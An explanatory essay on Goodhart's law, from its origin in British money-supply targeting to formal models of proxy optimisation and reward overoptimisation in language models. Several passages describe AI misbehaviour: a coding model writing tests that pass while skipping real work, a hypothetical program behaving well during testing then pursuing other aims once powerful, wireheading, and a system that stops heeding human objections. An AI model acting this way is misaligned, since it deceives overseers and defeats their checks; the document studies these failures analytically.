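# Goodhart's law and the difficulty of writing a cost function for systems that optimise on their own

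## Measures, targets and cost functions

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure becomes a less reliable guide once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and it began as a remark about the money supply. It has since been taken up by writers on education, medicine and science policy, and by researchers in artificial intelligence, whose systems strongly optimise whatever number a designer gives them. That number usually comes from a cost function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a score, which the system then minimises. The designer has to substitute something measurable for what they want, so an outcome can have a low score without being what they wanted.

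### Goodhart's remark and the money supply

In the late 1960s economists disagreed about whether the demand for money was predictable. The demand for money is the amount of cash and bank deposits that people choose to hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. If it is stable, a central bank that controls the growth of money can also control total spending and, through it, inflation. The Bank of England assigned Goodhart to test the idea on British data. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the results, which the Bank published in 1970, looked "econometrically quite stable" for both narrow money (M1) and the broader £M3, which also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3, largely because its staff could trace changes in it to the lending behind them. It also argued that, because the relationship was stable, interest rates could replace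 direct limits on bank lending, which were lifted in 1971.

Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of his estimating it. In 1972 and 1973, lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. He put much of the blame on the reform. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. M1, meanwhile, behaved as before. Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind had performed badly in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

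Goodhart stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. In his memoir, Goodhart dropped "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse". The original wording is better because the evidence supports only a tendency.

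Britain had no published money targets when Goodhart wrote the footnote. The government introduced them in 1976, during a sterling crisis, and in 1980 the Thatcher government made £M3 the centrepiece of its Medium-Term Financial Strategy, a multi-year plan for reducing inflation. Officials at the Bank, including Goodhart, warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for that role. That summer the government lifted the "corset", a limit on how fast banks could add interest-bearing deposits, and business that had gone around the limit quickly returned to the banks. The Bank had forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2% for the month, but it rose by nearly 5%. The old relationship implied that a surge in spending would follow, and officials waited anxiously for one for several years, but it did not happen. Inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted,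 even though £M3 overshot its target.

The break shows in velocity, which is national income divided by the stock of money. Official figures in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, put the velocity of broad money between 2.9 and 3.2 in every year from 1963 to 1971. It fell to 2.56 in 1974, rose to 3.67 in 1980 and fell to 2.64 in 1986. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* described the 1985 target as "in effect suspended". A year later, in the lecture *Financial change and broad money*, the Bank's Governor called the relationship between broad money and incomes "increasingly unpredictable" and said that two of six annual targets had been met. Hansard (1987) records that there was by then no formal target for broad money. The US Federal Reserve had similar trouble steering by M1, which had been reliable in Britain while the Bank was watching £M3.

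The popular version of the story overstates how clearly targeting was to blame for this. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a comparison across developed economies in which the targeted kind of money had a different relationship to the economy from the untargeted kinds, which fits the law. But Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, fitted an equation for £M3 to the years 1964 to 1985 and found no sign of a break after the 1971 reform. His equation also forecast well for twenty quarters beyond the data used to fit it. It worked because it included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. On that reading, people's demand for money was fairly steady, and a simple equation failed because it left out the interest banks were paying. Goodhart's own account of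 1972 and 1973 is similar, in that the banks wanted market share and nobody was trying to fool the Bank of England. This explanation would have been little help to a policymaker in 1980, who could hardly have put the interest rate on a new kind of account into a target.

### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

Most people who quote Goodhart's law use the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. Her sentence covers any measure and any target, whereas Goodhart wrote about a government exploiting a relationship between two quantities. It also omits his qualifier "tend to".

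Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell and, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, arguably predates Goodhart's law. It holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is about forecasting. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so an equation estimated under the old policy may fail under a new one, even if everyone is honest.

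### Goal, proxy and cost function

A goal is what people want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, parents and the local authority want a school's pupils to leave able to read, reason, work with other people and go on learning. Each summer the authority looks at the school's average test score, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. If the authority ranks every possible way of running the school by that score alone, its cost function is the score with a minus sign in front. (An objective, reward or utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that bigger is better.) The ability to work with other people is an omitted feature, because it is part of the goal but is not included in the score.

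Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outcomes for their score on the proxy. It is slight if the head teacher glances at the results once a year, and heavy if the authority closes schools based on them. The amount matters because, as the Reserve Bank of Australia paper points out, changing one's behaviour is costly. A small policy change may therefore leave most people behaving as before, though a series of small changes can add up.

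People use proxies because goals are hard or impossible to observe. Finding out whether a school had turned out capable adults would take twenty years, but the authority has to set its budget much sooner. Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this by letting *s* be a possible state of the system, *G*(*s*) its value by the goal and *M*(*s*) its value on the proxy. A regulator who does not know *G* uses *M* instead, choosing a threshold *c* and permitting only states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. A higher threshold puts more optimisation pressure on the proxy.

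Proxies often work. Where teachers cover the whole curriculum and nobody's job depends on the results, pupils who do well in an arithmetic test can mostly do arithmetic, and a school whose scores collapse usually has something wrong with it. Anyone who wants to abolish the test also has to propose a replacement. Experienced inspectors could grade schools instead, but their grades are also proxies and are harder to check than test scores.

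Suppose the school has 25 teaching hours a week and gives *t* of them to tested subjects. Each extra hour helps less than the last, so we can model the test score as √*t*. The goal gives equal weight to tested and untested subjects, so we can model it as √*t* + √(25 − *t*).

| Hours on tested subjects | Test score | Value by the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 12.5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
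| 16 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 21 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Up to 12.5 hours, the score and the goal rise together. A researcher who had only seen schools in that range would correctly report that test scores are a good guide to school quality. If an authority acted on this finding by telling every school to maximise its score, the schools would end up in the bottom row of the table, where education is worst even though scores are highest.

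### Three claims under one name

People who cite Goodhart's law may mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The mildest failure is a shortfall, where optimising the proxy gives less than the best attainable outcome, though perhaps more than doing nothing. Suppose the timetable fixes sixteen tested hours and nine untested ones, and the school then finds five more. If it gives all five to tested subjects, the value by the goal rises from 7.0 to about 7.6. If it gives them to untested subjects, the value rises to about 7.7. Chasing the score still helps the pupils, but slightly less than the alternative would. Almost any proxy that omits something will produce a shortfall somewhere, so a shortfall alone is a poor reason to stop using one.

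In a weak Goodhart effect, further optimisation of the proxy stops helping the goal. Suppose the school uses an idle half-hour to drill pupils in ruling out wrong answers on a multiple-choice paper. Scores rise, but the pupils learn no more and no less of the subject than they would have without the drill. The scores become a less useful measure for the authority.

In a strong Goodhart effect, further optimisation damages the goal, as happens in the table with every hour moved to tested subjects after 12.5. Most of the alarming uses of the law rely on this claim, which needs more evidence than the other two. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers both of the stronger claims, since it includes a metric used until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". But evidence that a measure has stopped tracking the goal is not enough to show that anyone is worse off.

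£M3 stopped being a good guide, but whether pursuing it did serious harm depended on how far the government was willing to go. By October 1985 it was not willing to go much further. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer explained that forcing £M3 back into its range would mean tightening policy more than other financial indicators justified. He let it overshoot because he could see those other indicators and remembered what the target was for. An automatic controller with £M3 as its cost function would have kept raising interest rates.

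That controller is the worrying case, though the remedy is easy in a toy example. Here, a cost function is complete if its best-scoring outcome is still good by the goal, however hard anyone optimises it. It does not have to copy the goal perfectly. For the school with 25 hours, a rule reserving ten of them for untested subjects would be enough. If the school maximised its score under that rule, it would spend fifteen hours on tested subjects and reach a value of 7.0, against a best possible 7.1. But whoever wrote the rule already knew what the score left out. In real schools, the score omits many features, including some that no one has thought of yet, and a head teacher under enough pressure may raise the average by turning weak pupils away, which no timetable rule would prevent.

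Cost functions are harder to write for larger systems. A proxy can diverge from its goal through several mechanisms, only some of which involve anyone gaming it. In markets and on online platforms, competition can push everyone towards a quantity that nobody chose as a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially critical for artificial intelligence, because the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and artificial intelligence supplies more of that power. Can anyone write a complete cost function for a system of many interacting people and machines, and if not, what should people do instead?

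## Four ways a measure separates from its goal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. He illustrated them with basketball, where taller players tend to be better. In the regressional example, a coach who picks players by height alone will get decent ones but will probably miss the best, who was 6′3″ at the time of the post. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk. The causal example is someone who takes up basketball to grow taller, which won't work. In the adversarial example, hopeful players may lie about their height once teams pick by it.

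Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each mechanism a simple model. The regressional and extremal mechanisms need only a person or machine that selects options by score. The causal mechanism also needs someone to change the system, and only the adversarial mechanism needs an opponent.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

The regressional mechanism operates whenever a proxy equals the goal plus some error. Selecting for high scores then selects both for the goal and for errors that happen to raise the score. The goal and the error both affect the score but not each other.

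Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants whose true ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The test adds an independent error with the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add, so test scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top test score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Ability and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each contributes half of it. The top scorer's expected ability is therefore about 2.3.

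The employer should still hire the winner. Expected ability is half the score at every level, so nobody with a lower score is a better bet, and an ability of 2.3 would put the winner in roughly the top 1% of applicants. Testing more people also continues to help:

| Applicants | Top test score | Ability of the top scorer | Ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
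| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As selection gets harder, the test scores overstate recruits' ability by more, but the employer still gets more able recruits. This is therefore a shortfall, not a weak or strong Goodhart effect. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that harder selection can become useless or harmful when very large errors are common enough.

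The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Optimizer’s curse* quotes their example, in which someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

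AI developers meet the same problem when a system generates candidate improvements to itself and keeps whichever scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies a formula from animal breeding: the true gain equals the measured gain multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. In the hiring example that share is one half. The paper also considers a change that lowers true performance by one point, where the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. A rule that accepts any positive measurement will accept this change about one time in six, and when it does, the change will appear to improve performance by about half a point on average.

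The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is, which statisticians call a Bayes estimate. The employer would halve every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change who is hired, because every score shrinks by the same proportion. A second test with independent errors would also remove the disappointment, if the employer used the first test to choose people and the second to estimate how good they are. To hire better people, the employer would need a more accurate test.

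Garrabrant calls the regressional mechanism by far the most benign of the four and recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway. That advice is only safe if the errors are of similar size. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten and lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random. The Bayes estimate changes the decision here because it shrinks the less accurate estimates far more than the more accurate ones.

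### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

In the extremal mechanism, optimisation moves a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why it might not. People may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, as would a researcher who had only seen schools with fewer than 12.5 tested hours a week. Or the relationship may itself change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Either can happen without anyone tampering with the proxy, because the relationship was already different in conditions nobody had observed.

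*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example about language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the example, a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to favour in their comparisons.

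| Answer | Frequency before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Of the three answers, C has the highest reward but the lowest quality. Before training, the model hardly ever gives C, and the average quality is 0.743. The reward looks like a good proxy because C is so rare and A beats B on both reward and quality. Across the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88.

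Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number *λ* sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, so 1/*λ* measures optimisation pressure. Gans shows that quality falls to 0.4 in the limit. Working out the steps in between shows how it gets there:

| Optimisation pressure (1/*λ*) | Share of answer C | Average reward | Average quality |
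|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 500 | over 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training helps because it replaces B with A. Once B is gone, the reward can rise further only by replacing A with C, which raises reward by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. At a pressure of about 120, the model becomes worse than it was before training, which is a strong Goodhart effect. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise from 0.62 to 0.64 while quality halved. Gans chose the numbers to produce this effect, so the example does not show how often it occurs. It does show that a high correlation between reward and quality on ordinary outputs does not rule it out.

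The remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a method called quantilisation, in which a system takes options from a source that people trust, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the proxy's average error over the trusted source is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. In Gans's example, the untrained model can serve as the trusted source. Picking at random from its top half gives an average quality of 0.88, which is better than anything in the table above. The top tenth gives 0.80, and the top fiftieth, which is all C, gives 0.40. The method works well if somebody chooses the right fraction, but the reward can't be used to find it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a designer can keep reducing the fraction, apparently improving performance, until the system suddenly fails.

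Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. If an AI system searches a huge range of options for the highest proxy value, it will tend to choose an option where the proxy most overstates the goal. A more powerful search will find smaller flaws in the proxy, and the system needs no ill will to exploit them.

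The Arbital article argues that a system can pursue the wrong goal even if it treats its utility function as an uncertain estimate of what people want and is cautious where it is unsure. Its designers must still define what it is estimating, and may get that wrong. Suppose they define human values by reference to human brains, in a way that turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. While the system knows little about brains, it is cautious and listens to objections. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, it is no longer uncertain, so it stops treating the objections as evidence.

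According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly written out the conditions under which the curse applies. The curse does little harm in the hiring example, because the top scorer is still the best choice out of a million.

### Causal: pushing on a symptom

The causal mechanism operates when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing something that correlates with it but does not cause it. Careful programmers write sound code and also tend to write many tests for it, because care leads to both. A company that buys from whichever supplier tests most will usually get sound code. If it instead orders a careless supplier to write more tests, the supplier will do so but remain as careless as before.

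Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in his original post, but coding agents have since provided one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a language model that, when asked to add tests, writes ones that pass but skips the development work that normally goes with them.

Intervening on a shared cause can weaken a proxy even when the intervention does some good. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils sit two tests with correlated results. If the teacher drills everyone in general test technique, scores may rise on both tests, but pupils no longer differ in technique, so each result becomes a poorer guide to the other. A proxy can fail this way even if the original relationship was understood correctly. An engineer may know exactly how wind speeds vary across a valley, but building a large number of windmills there will slow the wind.

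Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when people choose among existing cases instead of changing them. The software company was safe from this kind of failure while it was only picking a supplier. People who have to intervene can first check whether the proxy causes the goal. The company could randomly assign half its teams to write more tests, then compare how many faults each half's customers find.

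### Adversarial: someone else learns the proxy

In the adversarial mechanism, other agents with different goals learn the proxy and exploit it. Suppose a city buys software by scoring bids on quality plus the polish of the presentation. At first polish is harmless noise, like luck in the hiring test. Then a supplier finds out how the scoring works, prepares several bids, and puts the most polish on those that would earn it the most profit. When the city picks the highest-scoring bid, it selects partly for polish, and so for the supplier's profit. Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this form for Campbell's law. They separately treat the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the problem by paying people according to the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

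An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms. The supplier enlarged a regressional error. A seller could push a rating system into a range where it breaks down, or change the metric directly. Garrabrant points out that extreme cases are especially convenient for an adversary, who has to manipulate only the few highest-scoring options.

The optimisation can also produce its own opponent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of possible programs is bound to include some that follow adversarial strategies. Such a program might behave well throughout testing to avoid rejection, then pursue something else once it had the power to. Here, good behaviour in training is the proxy for the goal of permanent good behaviour. Developers would have trouble spotting the problem early, because the program has a reason to wait and a weaker search would not have found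 such a program.

Garrabrant suggests only two remedies. The first is to keep the metrics secret, as an employer can from its staff. He expects this to work against people but not against a superintelligent adversary. The second is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that an adversary cannot add anything to the winning plan. He stresses that this second remedy is not a good one, partly because it makes extremal failure more likely.

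Demski and Garrabrant think the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, first regressional, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If they are right, a system that passes every check at one level of optimisation may still fail at the next.

### Cases that fit more than one class

When a teacher who uses marks to promote learning alters them, Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal, because changing a mark does not teach anyone anything. They class the same act as adversarial when an education authority uses the marks to judge the teacher. The two cases need different remedies, because explaining the mistake might stop the first teacher, but the second already understands that altering marks does not improve learning.

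The British money supply is harder to classify. Garrabrant names the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original law, and the banks did have goals of their own. But on Goodhart's account they were competing for market share, not exploiting £M3. The authorities themselves introduced the 1971 reform that led the banks to compete, which suggests the causal class. Taylor's finding that the demand equation had left out an interest rate suggests the extremal class, since a rule that was good enough before the new accounts appeared was too simple afterwards.

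Other cases are hard to assign to one type. Garrabrant lists the winner's curse as regressional, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs one in data without noise. A model of how outcomes depend on a treatment is accurate over nearly all the historical data. But it recommends the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse, and predicts a large benefit when the real benefit is zero. Selection still favours an overestimate, as in the usual winner's curse, but the overestimate comes from extrapolation. Wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal, is also hard to classify. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it could be extremal, causal or a fifth type.

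Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the mechanisms "often occur together". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial class is too broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the others are mostly statistical, which makes it hard to show that the classes are separate or complete. Manheim conceded the overlap, replying that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

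The critic also argues that the regressional class "isn't Goodhart", because an imperfect measure that stays equally imperfect has not stopped being a good one. The hiring example supports this. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires further optimisation to be ineffective or harmful, but in that example it keeps helping indefinitely. The class belongs on the list mainly because of cases where the errors are unequal or very large.

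Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness* sorts failures by what the decision-maker got wrong. People may be mistaken about what causes what, about the shape of a relationship, or about how chance varies. Causal failures fall under the first heading and extremal ones under the second. The typology treats an adversary as one example of an environment that has changed since people studied it. This is tidier, but it groups a cheating supplier with a change in the weather, and only the supplier will respond to what the city does next. Garrabrant's classes are more useful for choosing a remedy, as long as nobody expects each failure to have only one.

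### How far the comparison with overfitting goes

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits the accidents of its training data and then predicts new data badly. A curve with enough bends can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and swing wildly between them. Its error on the ten points is a proxy for the goal, which is low error on future points. Both errors usually fall early in training. If the model overfits, the training error keeps falling while the error on new data rises, much as quality rose and fell in Gans's example. Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting as extremal, though luck also plays a part, because training favours whichever model happens to match the noise.

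The comparison is helpful because engineers have good defences against overfitting. They can stop training early, penalise complicated models, collect more data, or test the model on data held back from training. The held-back data serve as a second proxy with independent errors, like the employer's second test, but they become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries a thousand models and keeps the one that does best on the held-back data has again selected for luck, and *Decision System Engineering* cites evidence that the resulting error can be as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

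Goodhart's law differs from ordinary overfitting in what the proxy measures. In ordinary overfitting, training error and future error are the same quantity measured on different samples from the same source, so a large enough sample brings them together. A larger sample of arithmetic tests would measure arithmetic more precisely, but it still would not measure whether pupils can work with other people. A school authority cannot hold back data on that ability for checking, because it never recorded any. Choosing a model also has no effect on the data it will be tested on, whereas teachers and suppliers change what they do when they learn how they will be judged.

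## When optimising a proxy does harm

Optimising a proxy doesn't harm a feature it omits as long as nobody gains by giving that feature up. A school with idle hours can add arithmetic lessons without cutting art lessons. Once the timetable is full, each extra lesson replaces another, and an authority that counts only test scores will cut whatever the tests don't cover. A proxy that omits nothing can still do harm if it measures badly. The amount of harm depends on how often it makes very large errors and whether those errors favour bad options.

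### Features that compete for one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a state of the world as a list of features, each of which people want more of. Each feature has a minimum value, and raising any feature uses up part of a shared budget. The proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. A machine gradually changes the state, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible.

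If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and using that freed budget to increase a feature the proxy includes would produce a higher score. This is impossible, because the final state already has the highest score the budget allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the platform starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and wellbeing, a total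 of 18. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they maximise those. If revenue and engagement stay equal as they rise, and diversity and wellbeing stay equal as they fall, the total climbs to 20 and then drops to 14.1, with no diversity or wellbeing left.

The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) relies heavily on the shared budget. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper's assumptions of steady increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could miss this. The assumptions fail whenever an omitted feature helps the proxy. For example, a school that cares only about test scores will still serve breakfast if hungry pupils do badly in tests. The theorem therefore applies to features that compete with the proxy for time, money or attention, and anyone using it has to work out which ones do.

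### When the floor is bad enough

Driving every omitted feature to its floor is not necessarily harmful, because the floor may be tolerable or the features may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, compactness. Roughly, it holds if moving far enough in any one direction, ignoring the floors, eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any chosen level. When it holds and an omitted feature has a low enough floor, fully optimising the proxy pushes the goal below any chosen level.

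The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the proof about omitted features but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, which both have a floor of zero. The goal is *x* + *y*, the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimiser spends any unused budget before it sacrifices beauty:

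| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimising the proxy helps while the budget has slack. After that, each added unit of beauty brings less happiness than the last, and the goal ends well below its starting value of 6.

If the same world starts at (2, 2), the goal is initially 4. The end point is the same, so the goal finishes at about 4.25 and people are slightly better off than if they had done nothing. Neth calls compactness too weak because it holds in both cases and so can't be used to distinguish them. Compactness guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor of zero limits the damage. With a floor of −5, happiness would still reach only 4.32, and the goal would fall to about −0.7.

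Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that ranks every state in the same order but never falls below zero. Compactness then fails, even though the optimiser still takes the same path to the same lopsided state.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then falls short of the best attainable outcome, because it drives every omitted feature to its floor. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its floor and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current state. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but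 Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

These conditions also place weaker requirements on the goal. Compactness needs a numerical scale of value, while Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. Someone who doubts that a society's value can be expressed as a number can still accept both balance conditions.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it states that a world without the omitted feature would be worse than the present one, but it is still a useful check. A school authority can ask whether it would accept the highest possible scores in a school with no physical safety at all. It would not, so the cost function has to include safety or somebody has to protect it separately. The check also explains why crude proxies can work well in desperate conditions, such as a famine, when a country that maximises grain production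 has little to lose at first.

Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the burden of measuring the goal. In his example, optimising happiness alone gives up about 2.4 compared with the best state, from either starting point. If the burden of measuring beauty and pursuing the full goal would be smaller than that loss, people should accept it. Compared with doing nothing, optimising the proxy loses about 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains about 0.25 from (2, 2). These results describe where the process ends, and the theorem doesn't cover how long it takes to get there.

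Adding features to a proxy does not help if the proxy rewards the wrong ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either stay at an intermediate step or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* but after which the system must wait a long time. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of *M*/20 at the intermediate step. If the wait is long enough, the system gets more reward per unit of time by staying at the intermediate step, so it never goes on to the goal.

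### How often the proxy is badly wrong

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, as in the hiring example. They keep only options whose proxy score passes a threshold, then examine what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

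To see why, compare a good project worth 1 with a worthless project worth 0. To pass a threshold of 10, the good project needs an error of at least 9 and the worthless one needs at least 10. Selection favours the good project only to the extent that an error of at least 9 is more likely than one of at least 10. The table gives the good project's chance of passing as a multiple of the worthless project's. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³.

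| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, harder selection increasingly favours the good project, which is why the employer could safely test a million applicants. With exponential errors, the good project's advantage stays the same however hard the selection is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal lies between 0 and 1, its average rises and then levels off, which is a weak Goodhart effect.

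Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, so an enormous error is not much rarer than a slightly smaller one. At high thresholds, nearly every option that passes does so by luck. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options first increases, then falls back to what picking at random would give. This is a strong Goodhart effect because further selection undoes the earlier gains, although the outcome is no worse than not selecting at all. The result reverses if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. When a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest and very large errors are comparatively rare, an extremely high score is strong evidence that a project is exceptionally valuable.

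El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more tightly than about the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the hiring example, the correlation was only 0.71, yet selecting one applicant in a million still worked. A correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe without knowledge of the tail of the error.

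El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far its suggestions will change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had an actual score of 986, while another version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the example proves little about real platforms. Their formula gives a recommendation about a thousand times more credit for matching the user's taste exactly than for missing it by 0.1, so huge errors are easy to produce.

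### When bad options have the largest errors

So far the errors have been independent of the goal. Suppose instead that an investor picks funds by last year's return, and that reckless funds have the most erratic returns. The very top of the list will then consist mostly of reckless funds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse options. In their case, the average value of the selected options falls without limit as selection tightens.

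Among heavy-tailed errors, a lighter tail can make the damage come faster. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example with power-law errors, in which large errors go with low values of the goal. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the paper's formula gives an average goal value of about 1/100 for one power law and about 1/10,000 for another with a lighter tail. The paper also shows that if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising the goal, even when the two are correlated.

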